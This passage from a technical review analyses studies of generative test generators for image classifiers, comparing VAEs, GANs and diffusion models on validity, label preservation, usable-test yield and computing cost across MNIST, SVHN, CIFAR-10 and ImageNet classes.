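
$$\frac{\binom{10}{4}}{\binom{30}{4}} = \frac{210}{27{,}405} \approx 0.008$$

Fisher's exact test gives the same p-value. That value depends on leaving out the ten disputed images, and counting them all as valid would raise it to about 0.11. The difference in label preservation, five of six against 20 of 20, could easily be due to chance.

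Riccio and Tonella think the probable cause is that feature perturbation keeps the generator's activations within the range observed in training, while SINVAD doesn't. A generator learns to make sensible images only from values like those used in training, so values outside that range can produce images that make no sense. They offer the same explanation for SINVAD's failure to preserve labels on SVHN.

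The half of this explanation that concerns SINVAD is plausible. As they describe it, SINVAD adds a random draw from a standard bell curve to one latent number at a time. BigGAN's latent numbers come from a standard bell curve too, so they have a standard deviation of 1. Adding one more draw raises it to √2, or about 1.4, and if *k* changes to the same number accumulate, it becomes

$$\sqrt{1 + k}$$

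About 0.3% of ordinary latent numbers lie more than 3 from zero. The share rises to 3.4% after one change and 13% after three. The calculation leaves out selection, which keeps some changes and discards others, but it shows how quickly an unrestricted search can reach values that were rare in the generator's training.

The half that concerns feature perturbation is weaker, because the method doesn't keep each activation within its usual range. *Investigating Distributional Robustness* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), the original version of the 2020 paper described earlier, limits only the combined size of the changes.

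Dunn and colleagues come closest to setting a real limit in their MNIST generator. Its first layer ends in a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so the second layer never receives a negative number in training. They make their changes before this function so that the search can't introduce negative values. But on MNIST, feature perturbation kept no more labels than SINVAD did, and they don't describe a similar safeguard for BigGAN, with which the tool did best.

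A more defensible version of the explanation is that feature perturbation makes smaller changes and aims them better. It starts with no change, follows the gradient towards the wrong label, and stops soon after reaching it. SINVAD tries random changes, most of which have little effect on the classifier's decision. In a space of 100 dimensions, a random step typically moves about a tenth as far in a given direction as a step of the same length taken in that direction. Selecting the best variants makes up for some of this, but a random search will still tend to move further before the label changes.

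SINVAD was also not tuned for BigGAN. Kang and colleagues had chosen its settings for VAEs, whereas Dunn and colleagues had developed feature perturbation with BigGAN. A step size that works in a VAE's latent space may be too large in BigGAN's. Riccio and Tonella ran each tool in the configuration its developers recommended, which is normally fair, but no recommended configuration existed for SINVAD with BigGAN.

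The class label given to BigGAN may also have contributed. If the label stayed on "pizza" throughout SINVAD's search, changing the latent vector could not easily produce a convincing picture of something else. The search might then have had to distort the pizza badly to change the classifier's answer. That would explain why SINVAD's images lost their labels on SVHN and their validity on ImageNet, but nobody has tested this explanation.

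Feature perturbation's perfect score probably overstates how well it works, too. In the experiments by Dunn and colleagues, which used many ImageNet classes, judges typically rejected about 28% of BigGAN's images even before the search had changed them. At that rate, the chance that all 20 images would be acceptable is 0.72<sup>20</sup>, or roughly one in 700. Either pizza is an unusually easy class for BigGAN, or the workers were more lenient than the judges, perhaps because "pizza" was one of only four answers they could choose. The tool might do much worse on other classes, such as dogs or screwdrivers.

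Even with these caveats, the generator alone doesn't decide the outcome. Even if the class was easy, it was equally easy for SINVAD, which still produced images that people couldn't recognise. The ImageNet result is good evidence that how a tool searches can matter a great deal. However, it comes from one class and can't show which feature of the search made the difference.

### Why pixel changes kept more labels

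On MNIST, at least 92% of the images from DLFuzz and DeepXplore, the two tools that change pixels directly, kept their labels, compared with little more than half for the two generative tools. The difference arises because turning a 5 into a 6 means closing the lower loop, which requires changing a whole group of neighbouring pixels from black to white. Faint noise spread over the image won't do that, but a generative model can do it with a small change to its latent vector because it has learned how strokes fit together.

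Researchers who change pixels often limit each pixel's change to 16 of its 255 brightness levels, or about 6%. Dunn and colleagues compared 1,000 BigGAN seeds with their altered versions, and every alteration exceeded that limit. In many of the images, at least one pixel had gone from one extreme of brightness to the other.

Many pixels in an image can change without altering what it shows, as when a dog moves across a lawn. Pixel distance can't distinguish that change from one that turns the dog into a wolf, so a tool that keeps the distance small avoids both. This keeps the label correct, but leaves out most of the variation that a developer might want to test.

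The protection also depends on keeping the total change small. Riccio and Tonella say the pixel tools in their study didn't guarantee this. DeepXplore's brightness changes could build up until a digit was almost completely white or black, and people rejected 19% of its MNIST images. DLFuzz used gentler changes, and people rejected none of its MNIST images.

Riccio and Tonella argue that pixel tools add little new because their tests stay close to the seeds. The tools also add noise that a working camera would rarely produce. Riccio and Tonella consider such tests more relevant to security, where an attacker might add noise deliberately, than to checking how a classifier will cope with ordinary use. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't measure diversity, so the study can't show how much more variety the generative tools provided.

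They suggest combining the two approaches. A generative model would first make new images, an automatic checker would remove the invalid ones, and a pixel tool would then slightly change the rest until the classifier erred. This should give more varied tests than pixel changes alone and preserve more labels than a latent search. It would still need a way to confirm each new image's label, since the pixel changes can only preserve a label that was already correct.

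### Validity was no longer enough

Before this study, researchers who compared test generators had mostly counted failures or measured how thoroughly the tests exercised a network's internal parts. Some had begun to check validity automatically, but the comparisons assumed that the images kept their labels. Riccio and Tonella were the first to test this assumption across several tools. They reported that 88% of the images were valid on average, but only 69% of the valid ones kept their label.

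On SVHN, SINVAD was among the best tools when judged on validity alone. When labels were also considered, only about 8% of the images that its raters agreed on were usable tests. A developer who trusted the expected labels would count dozens of the classifier's correct answers as errors. Retraining on those images would then teach the classifier to make real errors, such as labeling a 1 as a 5.

Riccio and Tonella recommended that tools include a way to preserve labels as well as a check on validity, and the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues later scored both. The benchmark also addressed a gap in the design of Riccio and Tonella's study. The tools compared on the digit datasets differed in both generator and search, while those compared on ImageNet differed only in search. Finding out what the generator contributes required keeping the search the same and changing only the generator.

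## The 2024 benchmark: one search, three generator families

In December 2024, Maryam, Riccio and colleagues published an experiment that connected VAEs, GANs and diffusion models to a single search procedure and ran all three against the same classifiers. They presented the work at ICST, a software-testing conference, in April 2025. The comparison is much fairer than the earlier ones, but the generators still differed in several ways besides their family, and some of those differences could have affected the ranking.

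The benchmark's five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. Each task had one VAE, one GAN and one diffusion model, for a total of 15 test generators. Each generator started from 100 seeds and ran at two perturbation steps, which gave 3,000 attempts in all. Crowd workers then judged the failures, much as in Riccio and Tonella's study.

Within each task, all three generators were tested on the same classifier. Classifier accuracy was 99.46% on MNIST, 95.20% on SVHN, 86.38% on CIFAR-10 and 75.00% on ImageNet. Because accuracy fell as the images became more complex, any trend from simple to complex images is also a trend from more accurate to less accurate classifiers.

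### One round of the search

The search is the one outlined earlier for a seed that shows a 9. Every image *x* receives a fitness score, and lower is better:

$$f(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

Here σ<sub>i</sub>(x) is the classifier's score for class *i*. The formula gives the gap, which started at 0.95 in that example and turns negative when the classifier fails. The rival can change from round to round, so a 9 that starts to resemble a 4 may end up labelled 7. Unlike SINVAD's fitness function, this one doesn't include the distance from the seed, so an image can change a great deal without penalty as long as the gap shrinks.

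The search begins with 25 altered copies of the seed's latent vector. In each round, the generator turns the 25 vectors into images and the classifier scores them. If any gap is negative, the search returns the image with the lowest gap and stops. Otherwise it keeps the ten best vectors unchanged and replaces the other 15 with new ones. If a seed produces no failure in 250 rounds, the search will have tested at most 3,760 different images.

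To make each new vector, the program picks two parents at random from the ten survivors, cuts both at the same random point, and joins the front of one to the back of the other. This is called single-point crossover. For example, if vectors had only four numbers, cutting the parents (0.50, 1.20, −0.30, 0.80) and (0.51, 1.18, −0.31, 0.79) in the middle would give (0.50, 1.20, −0.31, 0.79). Because every vector descends from the same seed, crossover combines small differences rather than merging two unrelated pictures.

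Mutation then adds noise to every number. To set the perturbation step, Maryam and colleagues produced 1,000 seeds with each generator and took the difference between the largest and smallest latent numbers. They divided this range by 10,000 to get a low step and by 1,000 to get a high one. For a GAN that takes 100 numbers from a standard bell curve, the values would run from about −4.4 to 4.4. That is a range of 8.8, so the low step would be 0.00088 and the high step 0.0088. If a latent number is at 0.50 and its random draw is 1.3, it becomes

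$$0.50 + 0.00088 \times 1.3 \approx 0.5011 \quad \text{(low)} \qquad 0.50 + 0.0088 \times 1.3 \approx 0.5114 \quad \text{(high)}$$

Finally, the program clamps the vector to the range observed in training, so a 4.43 would become 4.40. The published algorithm clamps the new vectors but not the first 25, which hardly matters because the first changes are so small.

### How far the search can move

These starting steps are tiny for a GAN whose latent numbers have a standard deviation of 1. If the step never grew and selection favoured no direction, a typical latent number would move by about 0.00088 × √250, or 0.014, over 250 rounds at the low step, and by about 0.14 at the high one. Selection adds to the movement in useful directions, but a difficult seed may need the doubling rule.

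The step doubles only when the best gap is exactly the same as in the previous round, and any improvement resets it. Ten doublings in a row multiply the step by 1,024, which makes the high step larger than the generator's whole latent range and the low step about a tenth of that range. The two settings therefore describe only how the search starts. A search that improves slightly in every round keeps taking tiny steps until its budget runs out, whereas one that gets stuck soon makes large jumps. Maryam and colleagues don't report how often each family got stuck, so it's hard to know how different the two settings were in practice.

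The step was tied to the range to make the families comparable, since their latent numbers have different scales. But the same fraction of the range can change one generator's images much more than another's. The generator whose images change more will then tend to reach a failure in fewer rounds, even if its tests are no better. A stricter control would have been to adjust each step until one mutation changed the images by the same average amount, measured by LPIPS, for example.

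Clamping raises a similar problem. Maryam and colleagues say their preliminary experiments confirmed that it was essential for validity, but it is a loose restriction. A vector of 100 numbers all equal to 4 is within the limits, yet its length is 40, whereas a random vector from the same bell curve has a length of about 10. The generator would almost never have received a vector that long in training. Maryam and colleagues credit the idea of clamping to Dunn and colleagues, whose method capped the combined size of the changes.

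How tightly a tool restricts its latent vectors can greatly affect how many of its tests people accept. Merabishvili and colleagues tested this on MNIST with truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards their average. With the same generator and classifier, people accepted 11 of 25 tests without truncation and 20 of 25 when ψ was 0.6, while diversity fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Truncation is also common with BigGAN, but Maryam and colleagues don't say whether they used it or at what value.

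### The 15 generators

The numbers in brackets are latent sizes, meaning how many numbers each latent vector contains.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer each in encoder and decoder (400) | Conditional DCGAN (100) | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on MNIST (16,384) |
| SVHN | Convolutional (800) | Conditional DCGAN (100) | The same, fine-tuned on SVHN (16,384) |
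| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional (1,024) | Conditional DCGAN (100) | The same, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 (16,384) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear and pizza | Larger, with several fully connected and convolutional layers (512) | BigGAN (128) | The same, fine-tuned on each class separately (16,384) |

The VAEs for the three smaller datasets came from code that Kang and colleagues released with SINVAD. The MNIST VAE has 1,600 units in its hidden layer. For ImageNet, Maryam and colleagues used code from a public notebook on Kaggle, a data-science website.

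Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a text-to-image model already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. Training it from scratch for each dataset wasn't feasible, so Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned it for five epochs, or passes through the data. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

So the models differed greatly in how advanced they were, especially on ImageNet, where a VAE from a notebook was compared with BigGAN and Stable Diffusion. The VAE also had to compress ImageNet images much more than those in the other datasets. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, or about two for each of the VAE's latent numbers, and a CIFAR-10 image has three per latent number. At the classifier's resolution, an ImageNet image has 150,528 values, or 294 per latent number. Heavy blurring would be expected, and it biases the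 ImageNet tasks against VAEs as a family. Kang and colleagues had already shown that a much deeper VAE loses far fewer seeds on small ImageNet images.

The GANs had the opposite problem. BigGAN was a strong choice for ImageNet, but DCGAN is an early and fairly simple design, which may have held GANs back on CIFAR-10. Better GANs existed for CIFAR-10, including StyleGAN2-ADA, which Merabishvili and colleagues later used. The difference in quality matters less on MNIST, where simple models are good enough.

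### Real images or samples

The search used encoded test images as seeds for the VAEs and random samples for the GANs and diffusion models. This affects the families differently at each stage of the yield calculation.

Using encoded seeds puts the VAEs at a disadvantage when the classifier checks the seeds. An encoded seed starts as an image that was not in the training data of either the VAE or the classifier, and it loses detail in reconstruction. The GANs' sampled seeds only have to look like typical members of their class. Since the GANs were trained on the same images as the classifiers, their samples are likely to resemble images that the classifier already classifies well.

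The VAEs have the advantage on label preservation because somebody has already checked the label of each test image. If a GAN drew a 4 when asked for a 9 and the classifier called it a 9, the seed would pass. The search might then end as soon as the classifier correctly called the image a 4, and the image would count as a failure.

The seed check can also make a poor VAE look better than it is. Of the 100 teddy-bear images passed through the ImageNet VAE, the classifier accepted only 14. These were probably among the clearest, so later percentages based on them may not apply to the 86 rejected images. Yield avoids this problem because it counts all 100 seeds.

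The seed images also differed between families, so one set may have been easier than another. With 100 seeds each, chance alone probably isn't a major problem, though it matters more where few seeds survive.

### Being told the class

As in Riccio and Tonella's study, the VAEs were unconditional and the GANs received a class label. The diffusion models received a written prompt. The label or prompt stayed the same throughout the search.

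An unconditional VAE isn't given a class label, so it can turn a 9 into a clear 4. The VAEs will therefore probably produce more failures and need shorter searches, but yield fewer usable tests. The conditional generators should preserve the label more often, though perhaps fewer of their images will be valid.

The lack of a class label also explains the choice of seeds. A tester can't choose which digit an unconditional VAE generates, so the easiest way to get a seed with a known label is to encode a real image of that digit. A conditional VAE would have removed both differences, because it can generate a requested class from a random vector, as a conditional GAN does. Alternatively, running the same GAN with and without class labels would have shown how much conditioning contributes. Maryam and colleagues tried neither, so their results can't separate the effect of using a GAN from the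 effect of conditioning on the class.

### Outside training and loose guidance

Maryam and colleagues trained each generator on the same images as the classifier under test to make the comparison fair. But Stable Diffusion had already been trained on far more pictures than any of the four datasets contains, including pizzas and teddy bears that were absent from the training data for BigGAN and the VAE. Fine-tuning it separately on each ImageNet class gave it a further advantage, because BigGAN had to cover all 1,000 classes with one network.

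On photographs, both advantages should make the images more recognisable and more faithful to the prompt. They might also produce more failures, because the classifier has to label kinds of picture missing from its own training data. Such failures can be useful tests, but they may result more from the additional pictures than from diffusion itself. The outside training is less helpful on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that a model trained on colour images may have struggled to adapt to MNIST's greyscale digits.

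Another complication is Stable Diffusion's guidance scale, where a higher value ties an image more closely to its prompt and a lower one allows more variety. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 when they generated the seeds and 1.4 during the search. They say this promotes variety among the seeds and keeps images true to their label during the search, but by their own description of the scale, these settings should have the opposite effect.

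Changing the guidance scale also affects the search's starting image, because the same latent vector usually gives a different image at 1.4 than at 3.5. Some of the diffusion models' failures may therefore come mostly from the looser guidance rather than the search. That would raise their failure counts and shorten their searches, and fewer of their images might keep their labels. Neither of the other families had a similar change between the seed and the search. A control run using unchanged latent vectors at the lower scale would show how many seeds fail for this reason alone.

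### From 100 numbers to 16,384

Latent size varied more than any other setting, from 100 numbers in the small GANs to 16,384 in the diffusion models. A mutation changes every number at once. For a perturbation step δ and a latent size *d*, it moves the whole vector by a distance of about

$$\delta\sqrt{d}$$

which is 10δ for the small GANs and 128δ for the diffusion models. Only a little of this movement helps the search. Measured along the one direction that closes the gap fastest, a random change is typically about δ long, whatever the latent size. At equal steps, a diffusion model therefore makes nearly 13 times as much incidental change in latent space for the same movement in the useful direction.

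It isn't clear which family this favours. The incidental changes might turn a pizza into some other dish, or they might only rearrange its toppings. A diffusion vector is also about 13 times as long, so the incidental change is no larger in proportion. The step itself is slightly biased, because 1,000 long vectors contain more extreme values than 1,000 short ones. If both families draw from a standard bell curve, the diffusion models' range, and so their step, would be more than a fifth larger than the small GANs'. This should make the diffusion models' failures slightly quicker to find.

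Latent size is also a poor guide to how much freedom the search has. A VAE may barely use some of its latent dimensions, and changing those would hardly affect the image. Kang and colleagues' later version of SINVAD included a step to identify which dimensions mattered, but the benchmark's search treats them all alike.

The shared budget of 250 rounds also favours diffusion models, which take far longer to produce each image and would complete fewer rounds than the other generators under an equal time limit.

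### One model of each kind, and no measure of diversity

Maryam and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to check whether differences in failures, validity and label preservation could be due to chance. The test accounts for chance variation in which seeds came up, but not in training. They report results for one trained model per family on each dataset and describe no repeated runs, so the tests cannot show whether a second GAN, trained in the same way from a different random start, would do much better or worse. Results can vary considerably within one family, as they did among the 90 VAEs that Toledo and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST.

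The code, models and data are public, so others can repeat the searches. In *GIFTbench* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues described a version of the software with a web interface that lets users run all three families against their own classifiers. They demonstrated it on ten pizza seeds per family at the low step. The GAN did best, with failures from nine of its ten seeds, which is consistent with its 87 failures from 100 seeds in the benchmark. They acknowledge that ten seeds are too few to establish a ranking, and they don't describe repeating the full experiment.

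Neither publication measures diversity. The benchmark returns at most one failure per seed, so a generator can't inflate its count with many variants of one seed, but the seeds themselves may be similar. The VAEs started from 100 different real images, whereas a GAN with partial mode collapse might have supplied 100 seeds in only a few styles. Leaving out diversity therefore probably favors the GANs most. It may also hide repetition among the diffusion models' seeds, which came from a fixed prompt for each class at the higher guidance scale. Computing LPIPS on the usable tests would be a simple check, but Maryam and colleagues still listed greater diversity as future work in 2026.

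## What the benchmark found, and how the ranking depends on the measure

Diffusion models produced the most usable tests on CIFAR-10 and on both ImageNet classes, often by a wide margin. The GANs produced the most on MNIST and SVHN at the high perturbation step. The VAEs never produced the most usable tests, but they came first on several of the other measures that Maryam and colleagues reported.

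The table shows the results for each set of 100 seeds before validity is considered. Each cell gives the result at the high step, with the low step in brackets. The average number of rounds covers all accepted seeds and counts a seed that never led to a failure as 250 rounds.

| Task | Generator | Seeds accepted | Failures | Average rounds | Valid failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 99 (4) | 63 (245) | 73 (2) |
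| | GAN | 99 | 96 (8) | 107 (242) | 67 (6) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 (44) | 27 (165) | 35 (20) |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 66 (33) | 27 (178) | 26 (17) |
| | GAN | 84 | 83 (36) | 39 (182) | 30 (11) |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 95 (66) | 13 (131) | 22 (26) |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 39 (32) | 20 (119) | 12 (17) |
| | GAN | 69 | 69 (46) | 26 (140) | 22 (21) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 (78) | 14 (86) | 54 (47) |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 (14) | 1.4 (14) | 14 (11) |
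| | GAN | 85 | 85 (85) | 26 (98) | 71 (63) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 (86) | 6.6 (48) | 82 (79) |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 (25) | 2.6 (13) | 20 (23) |
| | GAN | 99 | 99 (87) | 48 (173) | 86 (77) |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 73 (71) | 13 (84) | 73 (70) |

### Failures and search length

At the high step, 1,104 of the 1,108 accepted seeds led to a failure. Counting failures at this step therefore ranks the generators by how many seeds the classifier accepted, which has little to do with how good they are at finding errors.

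The low step separates the three generators better, especially on MNIST, where the VAE found four failures, the GAN eight and the diffusion model 44. The average search lengths there mostly reflect seeds that used all 250 rounds without finding a failure. The VAE's average of 245 rounds comes from 95 such seeds and four that found a failure after an average of about 136. Successful seeds took an average of about 152 rounds with the GAN and 81 with the diffusion model. Some of the diffusion model's lead may come from the lower guidance scale used during its search.

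The VAE needed fewer rounds than the GAN in nine of the ten combinations of task and step. Maryam and colleagues credit the VAE's smoother latent space, in which changing the vector tends to affect the image directly. They may be right, but the VAE's lack of a class label should also shorten its searches. On ImageNet, a simpler explanation is that the VAE had few seeds left.

### Why the VAE lost most of its ImageNet seeds

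The classifier accepted 99 of the VAE's seeds on MNIST, 66 on SVHN, 39 on CIFAR-10, 25 on pizza and 14 on teddy bear. Part of this drop comes from the classifiers, which make more mistakes on harder datasets even when the image is perfect. At the accuracies that Maryam and colleagues list, a VAE that copied every image exactly would have kept about 99 seeds on MNIST, 95 on SVHN, 86 on CIFAR-10 and 75 on an average ImageNet class. Relative to those figures, the VAE lost almost no seeds to reconstruction on MNIST, about 30% on SVHN, 55% on CIFAR-10, 67% on pizza and 81% on teddy bear. The last two percentages are rough, since pizzas and teddy bears may be easier or harder to classify than the average class.

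The number of seeds a VAE lost must depend on the detail the classifier needs as well as on compression. The ImageNet VAE compressed its images far more than the others did, but the SVHN VAE compressed its images slightly more than the CIFAR-10 one, at 3.8 pixel values per latent number compared with 3, and still lost far fewer seeds. A blurred house number is usually still legible, whereas a classifier may need fur or feathers to tell one animal from another.

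The loss isn't inherent to VAEs. Kang and colleagues' very deep VAE kept 88% of the classifier's correct answers on small ImageNet images. If a deep VAE did as well on full-size images, about 66 seeds per class would survive instead of 14 or 25.

The seeds that survived were probably close to failing already. At the high step, the teddy-bear search lasted 1.4 rounds on average. Each mutation at that step moves a latent number by about a thousandth of its range, so a typical number had probably moved by less than 0.2% of its range when the search ended. The failing image must have been almost the same as the reconstruction that the classifier had just accepted. The low-step result is consistent with this, since steps a tenth as large took ten times as many rounds.

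This makes the ImageNet VAE's short searches less impressive. Its tests may mainly show that the classifier performs poorly on blurred images, which a developer could learn more easily by blurring some photographs.

### Usable tests per 100 seeds

A failure is usable only if it also keeps its label. Each cell below gives the number of usable tests per 100 seeds, followed by the percentage of valid failures that kept their label. Bold marks the highest number at each step.

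| Task | VAE, high | GAN, high | Diffusion, high | VAE, low | GAN, low | Diffusion, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 (49%) | **42** (63%) | 12 (34%) | 2 (100%) | 5 (83%) | **6** (30%) |
| SVHN | 8 (31%) | **15** (50%) | 4 (18%) | 7 (41%) | 5 (45%) | **15** (58%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 (33%) | 5 (23%) | **37** (69%) | 5 (29%) | 4 (19%) | **29** (62%) |
| Teddy bear | 9 (64%) | 23 (32%) | **46** (56%) | 9 (82%) | 23 (37%) | **39** (49%) |
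| Pizza | 15 (75%) | 44 (51%) | **63** (86%) | 21 (91%) | 36 (47%) | **65** (93%) |

Maryam and colleagues tested the differences in each percentage for significance, but not the differences in usable tests per 100 seeds. In Fisher's exact tests on those counts, the diffusion model produced significantly more usable tests than both the VAE and the GAN on CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet classes, at both steps. The closest comparison, 39 against 23 on teddy bear, has a p-value of about 0.02. On MNIST at the high step, the diffusion model was just as clearly the worst of the three.

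On SVHN, the ranking depends on the step. The diffusion model had 15 usable tests to the GAN's 5 at the low step (p ≈ 0.03), but only 4 to the GAN's 15 at the high step (p ≈ 0.02).

The GAN produced more usable tests than the VAE in eight of the ten settings, but most of the differences were small.

| Setting | VAE | GAN | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, high | 36 | 42 | 0.47 |
| SVHN, high | 8 | 15 | 0.18 |
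| Teddy bear, low and high | 9 | 23 | 0.01 |
| Pizza, low | 21 | 36 | 0.03 |
| Pizza, high | 15 | 44 | below 0.001 |

In the four settings not listed, the GAN and the VAE differed by at most three tests, so only ImageNet gives good evidence that these GANs produced more usable tests than these VAEs. The four ImageNet results amount to only two independent comparisons, because each generator used the same seeds at both steps. They also compare BigGAN with a VAE from a public notebook.

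### How a generator can lose every stage but one and still win

The VAE kept the label on a larger share of its valid failures in seven of the ten settings, including all four on ImageNet. So the GAN is ahead on one measure and the VAE on another, often on the same images. The yield formula shows how this happens on pizza at the low step:

$$\text{VAE:}\quad 100 \times 0.25 \times 1.00 \times 0.92 \times 0.913 \approx 21$$

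$$\text{GAN:}\quad 100 \times 0.99 \times 0.879 \times 0.885 \times 0.468 \approx 36$$

After the seed check, the VAE did better at every stage. Its accepted seeds were 2.3 times as likely to become usable tests. But the GAN had four times as many accepted seeds, so it still produced more usable tests.

The VAE's higher label preservation on ImageNet is significant in some cases, at both steps on teddy bear and at the low step on pizza, though some of these percentages are based on as few as 11 images. Conditioning would lead one to expect the opposite result. The short searches probably explain it, because an image that has barely changed from a labelled photograph of a pizza is likely to still show a pizza.

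If the VAE's accepted seeds had continued to become usable tests at the same rate, it would have needed to keep 36 seeds to match the GAN on teddy bear at either step. On pizza it would have needed 43 at the low step and 73 at the high one. A VAE that kept 66 seeds would therefore beat the GAN in every case except pizza at the high step. This calculation favors the VAE, however, because sharper reconstructions would start further from the classifier's decision boundary, so the searches would be longer and might lose more labels.

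The ranking also depends on the measure for SVHN at the high step, where the loss of seeds was less extreme. Diffusion had the most accepted seeds, the most failures and the shortest searches. The VAE had the highest percentage of valid failures, though its lead could easily be due to chance, and the GAN had the most usable tests.

### How the ratings enter the count

In 182 surveys, 364 workers judged the failures, two to an image. Every survey included one image with an obvious answer, and Maryam and colleagues dropped workers who got it wrong. For ImageNet, workers chose from the expected class, the eight classes the classifier had predicted most often for that task, "another real-world object" and no real-world object.

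Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded images on which the two workers disagreed about validity. But their percentages divide the number of valid images by all the failures, so a disputed image counts the same as an invalid one. On MNIST at the high step, for example, the VAE's 73.74% is 73 out of 99. This is a sensible way to calculate yield, since a tester can't rely on a disputed image, but it lowers the validity rates relative to those in Riccio and Tonella's study, which leaves disputed images out of the total. If they were included, SINVAD's 90% on SVHN in that study would be 67%. The benchmark's VAE scored 39% at the high step and 52% at the low one, so it still did worse, but the gap is smaller than the one between the published percentages.

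If one worker calls an image a 4 and the other calls it a 9, the image is valid under the benchmark's rule because both named a digit. Maryam and colleagues don't explain whether such an image can count as keeping its label. If it can't, some of the label losses reflect disagreement between workers rather than a clear change of class.

The pizza results are roughly comparable with those of the earlier study because both used BigGAN. Riccio and Tonella's raters saw a pizza in all 20 images from feature perturbation. In the benchmark, at the high step, workers accepted 86 of 99 BigGAN failures as valid but saw a pizza in only 44 of them. One likely cause is that the benchmark's workers had 11 possible answers instead of four, including classes that the classifier had confused with pizza, so they had more chance to choose something else. The other is the benchmark's less restrained search.

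### Computer time and people's time

The number of rounds is a poor guide to cost. On MNIST, Maryam and colleagues measured 0.27 milliseconds per image for the VAE, 0.7 for the GAN and 961 for the diffusion model. A better measure is the computer time needed for each usable test:

$$\text{time per usable test} = \frac{\text{average rounds} \times 25 \times \text{time per image} \times \text{accepted seeds}}{\text{usable tests}}$$

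For the VAE on CIFAR-10 at the high step, this is 19.51 × 25 × 2.51 milliseconds × 39 ÷ 4, or about 12 seconds. The time people spend judging the images also matters. The number of images they must look at for each usable one is the number of failures divided by the number of usable tests. At the high step, the two figures are as follows.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 s, 2.8 images | 4.4 s, 2.3 images | 78 min, 7.3 images |
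| SVHN | 23 s, 8.3 images | 9.6 s, 5.5 images | 2.6 h, 24 images |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 s, 9.8 images | 15 s, 14 images | 26 min, 2.4 images |
| Teddy bear | 0.6 s, 1.6 images | 50 s, 3.7 images | 10 min, 1.9 images |
| Pizza | 1.3 s, 1.7 images | 56 s, 2.3 images | 12 min, 1.2 images |

The times are rough. They assume that the generator makes one image at a time, although a graphics card can make many together, and they leave out the classifier's computing time and the first batch of images for each seed. Leaving out the first batch matters only for the ImageNet VAE, whose true times are nearer one and two seconds. Correcting for all of this would not come close to closing the gap between diffusion and the other two.

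On MNIST and SVHN, there is no reason to use this diffusion model, since it wastes more computer time and more of people's time. On CIFAR-10, it takes 26 more minutes of computing per usable test than the VAE but saves about 15 judgments when two people judge each image. It is therefore cheaper than the VAE if one judgment costs more than about 106 seconds of computing, which is three cents at an assumed price of a dollar an hour for the graphics card.

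Training adds a fixed cost. These are the times that Maryam and colleagues report, on a single graphics card.

| Dataset | VAE | GAN | Diffusion (fine-tuning only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 min | 9 min | 6.8 h |
| SVHN | 1.6 h | 1.4 h | 9.5 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 h | 7.5 h | 6.0 h |
| ImageNet | 42 h | 15 days | 30 min |

The half-hour for ImageNet excludes Stable Diffusion's original training and covers only one class, whereas BigGAN's 15 days produced a generator for all 1,000 classes. Diffusion is much quicker to set up for a tester who needs only pizza images, but covering every class would mean repeating the half-hour 1,000 times, or about 21 days.

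Suppose a tester wants 37 usable CIFAR-10 tests, the number that the diffusion model produced from 100 seeds. At the benchmark's rates, the VAE would need about 925 seeds and the GAN 740. Their searches would take less than ten minutes, compared with 16 hours for the diffusion model. With training included, they would finish in under eight hours, compared with 22. But people would have to judge about 360 of the VAE's images or 510 of the GAN's, compared with 87 of the diffusion model's. Given equal computer time and enough people to sort the results, the VAE and GAN would produce far more usable CIFAR-10 tests than the diffusion model.

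On ImageNet, the VAE uses less of both resources than the GAN by this measure, but its supply of seeds is limited. Each attempt uses up a labelled photograph of the right class, and for the teddy bear class only nine in 100 led to a usable test. A GAN or diffusion model can sample new seeds indefinitely.

### Whether larger steps do harm

Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without compromising validity or label preservation, having found no clear evidence of harm across all the models. This is a fair description of the average. When the step went from low to high, the percentage of failures that were valid fell in eight of the 15 test generators and rose in seven. The percentage of valid failures that kept their label also fell in eight and rose in seven.

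But the larger step clearly worsened some results, which the averages don't show. The worst case was SVHN, where the diffusion model produced 95 failures with the larger step instead of 66, but fewer were valid (22 instead of 26) and far fewer were usable (4 instead of 15). The percentage of valid failures that kept their label fell from 58% to 18%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.008).

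With a larger step, validity on CIFAR-10 fell from 53% to 31% for the VAE and from 46% to 32% for the GAN. Neither drop is statistically significant alone, but the two combined are (p ≈ 0.02). The diffusion model's validity hardly changed, and its usable tests rose from 29 to 37. The searches took about 16 hours in total instead of four days. Whether a larger step lowers validity evidently depends on the generator as well as the dataset.

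The losses have two likely causes. First, the larger step also produces failures from seeds that small changes can't make fail, and these may fail only after the image has become unrecognisable. On SVHN, the VAE's larger step added 33 failures but only nine valid images and one usable test. Second, the search returns the most extreme failure in a batch, so a larger last step may push the image well into the other class, where people would also label it differently.

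Across all tasks and generators, the number of usable tests rose from 271 at the low step to 363 at the high step. MNIST accounts for 77 of the 92 extra tests, because the VAE and GAN had found hardly any failures there at the low step. On the other four tasks, the high step saved a lot of time but added few usable tests. A tester could reasonably start with the high step on simple digits, and on other images try both steps on a few seeds and have people check the results.

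### Where the prose and the table disagree

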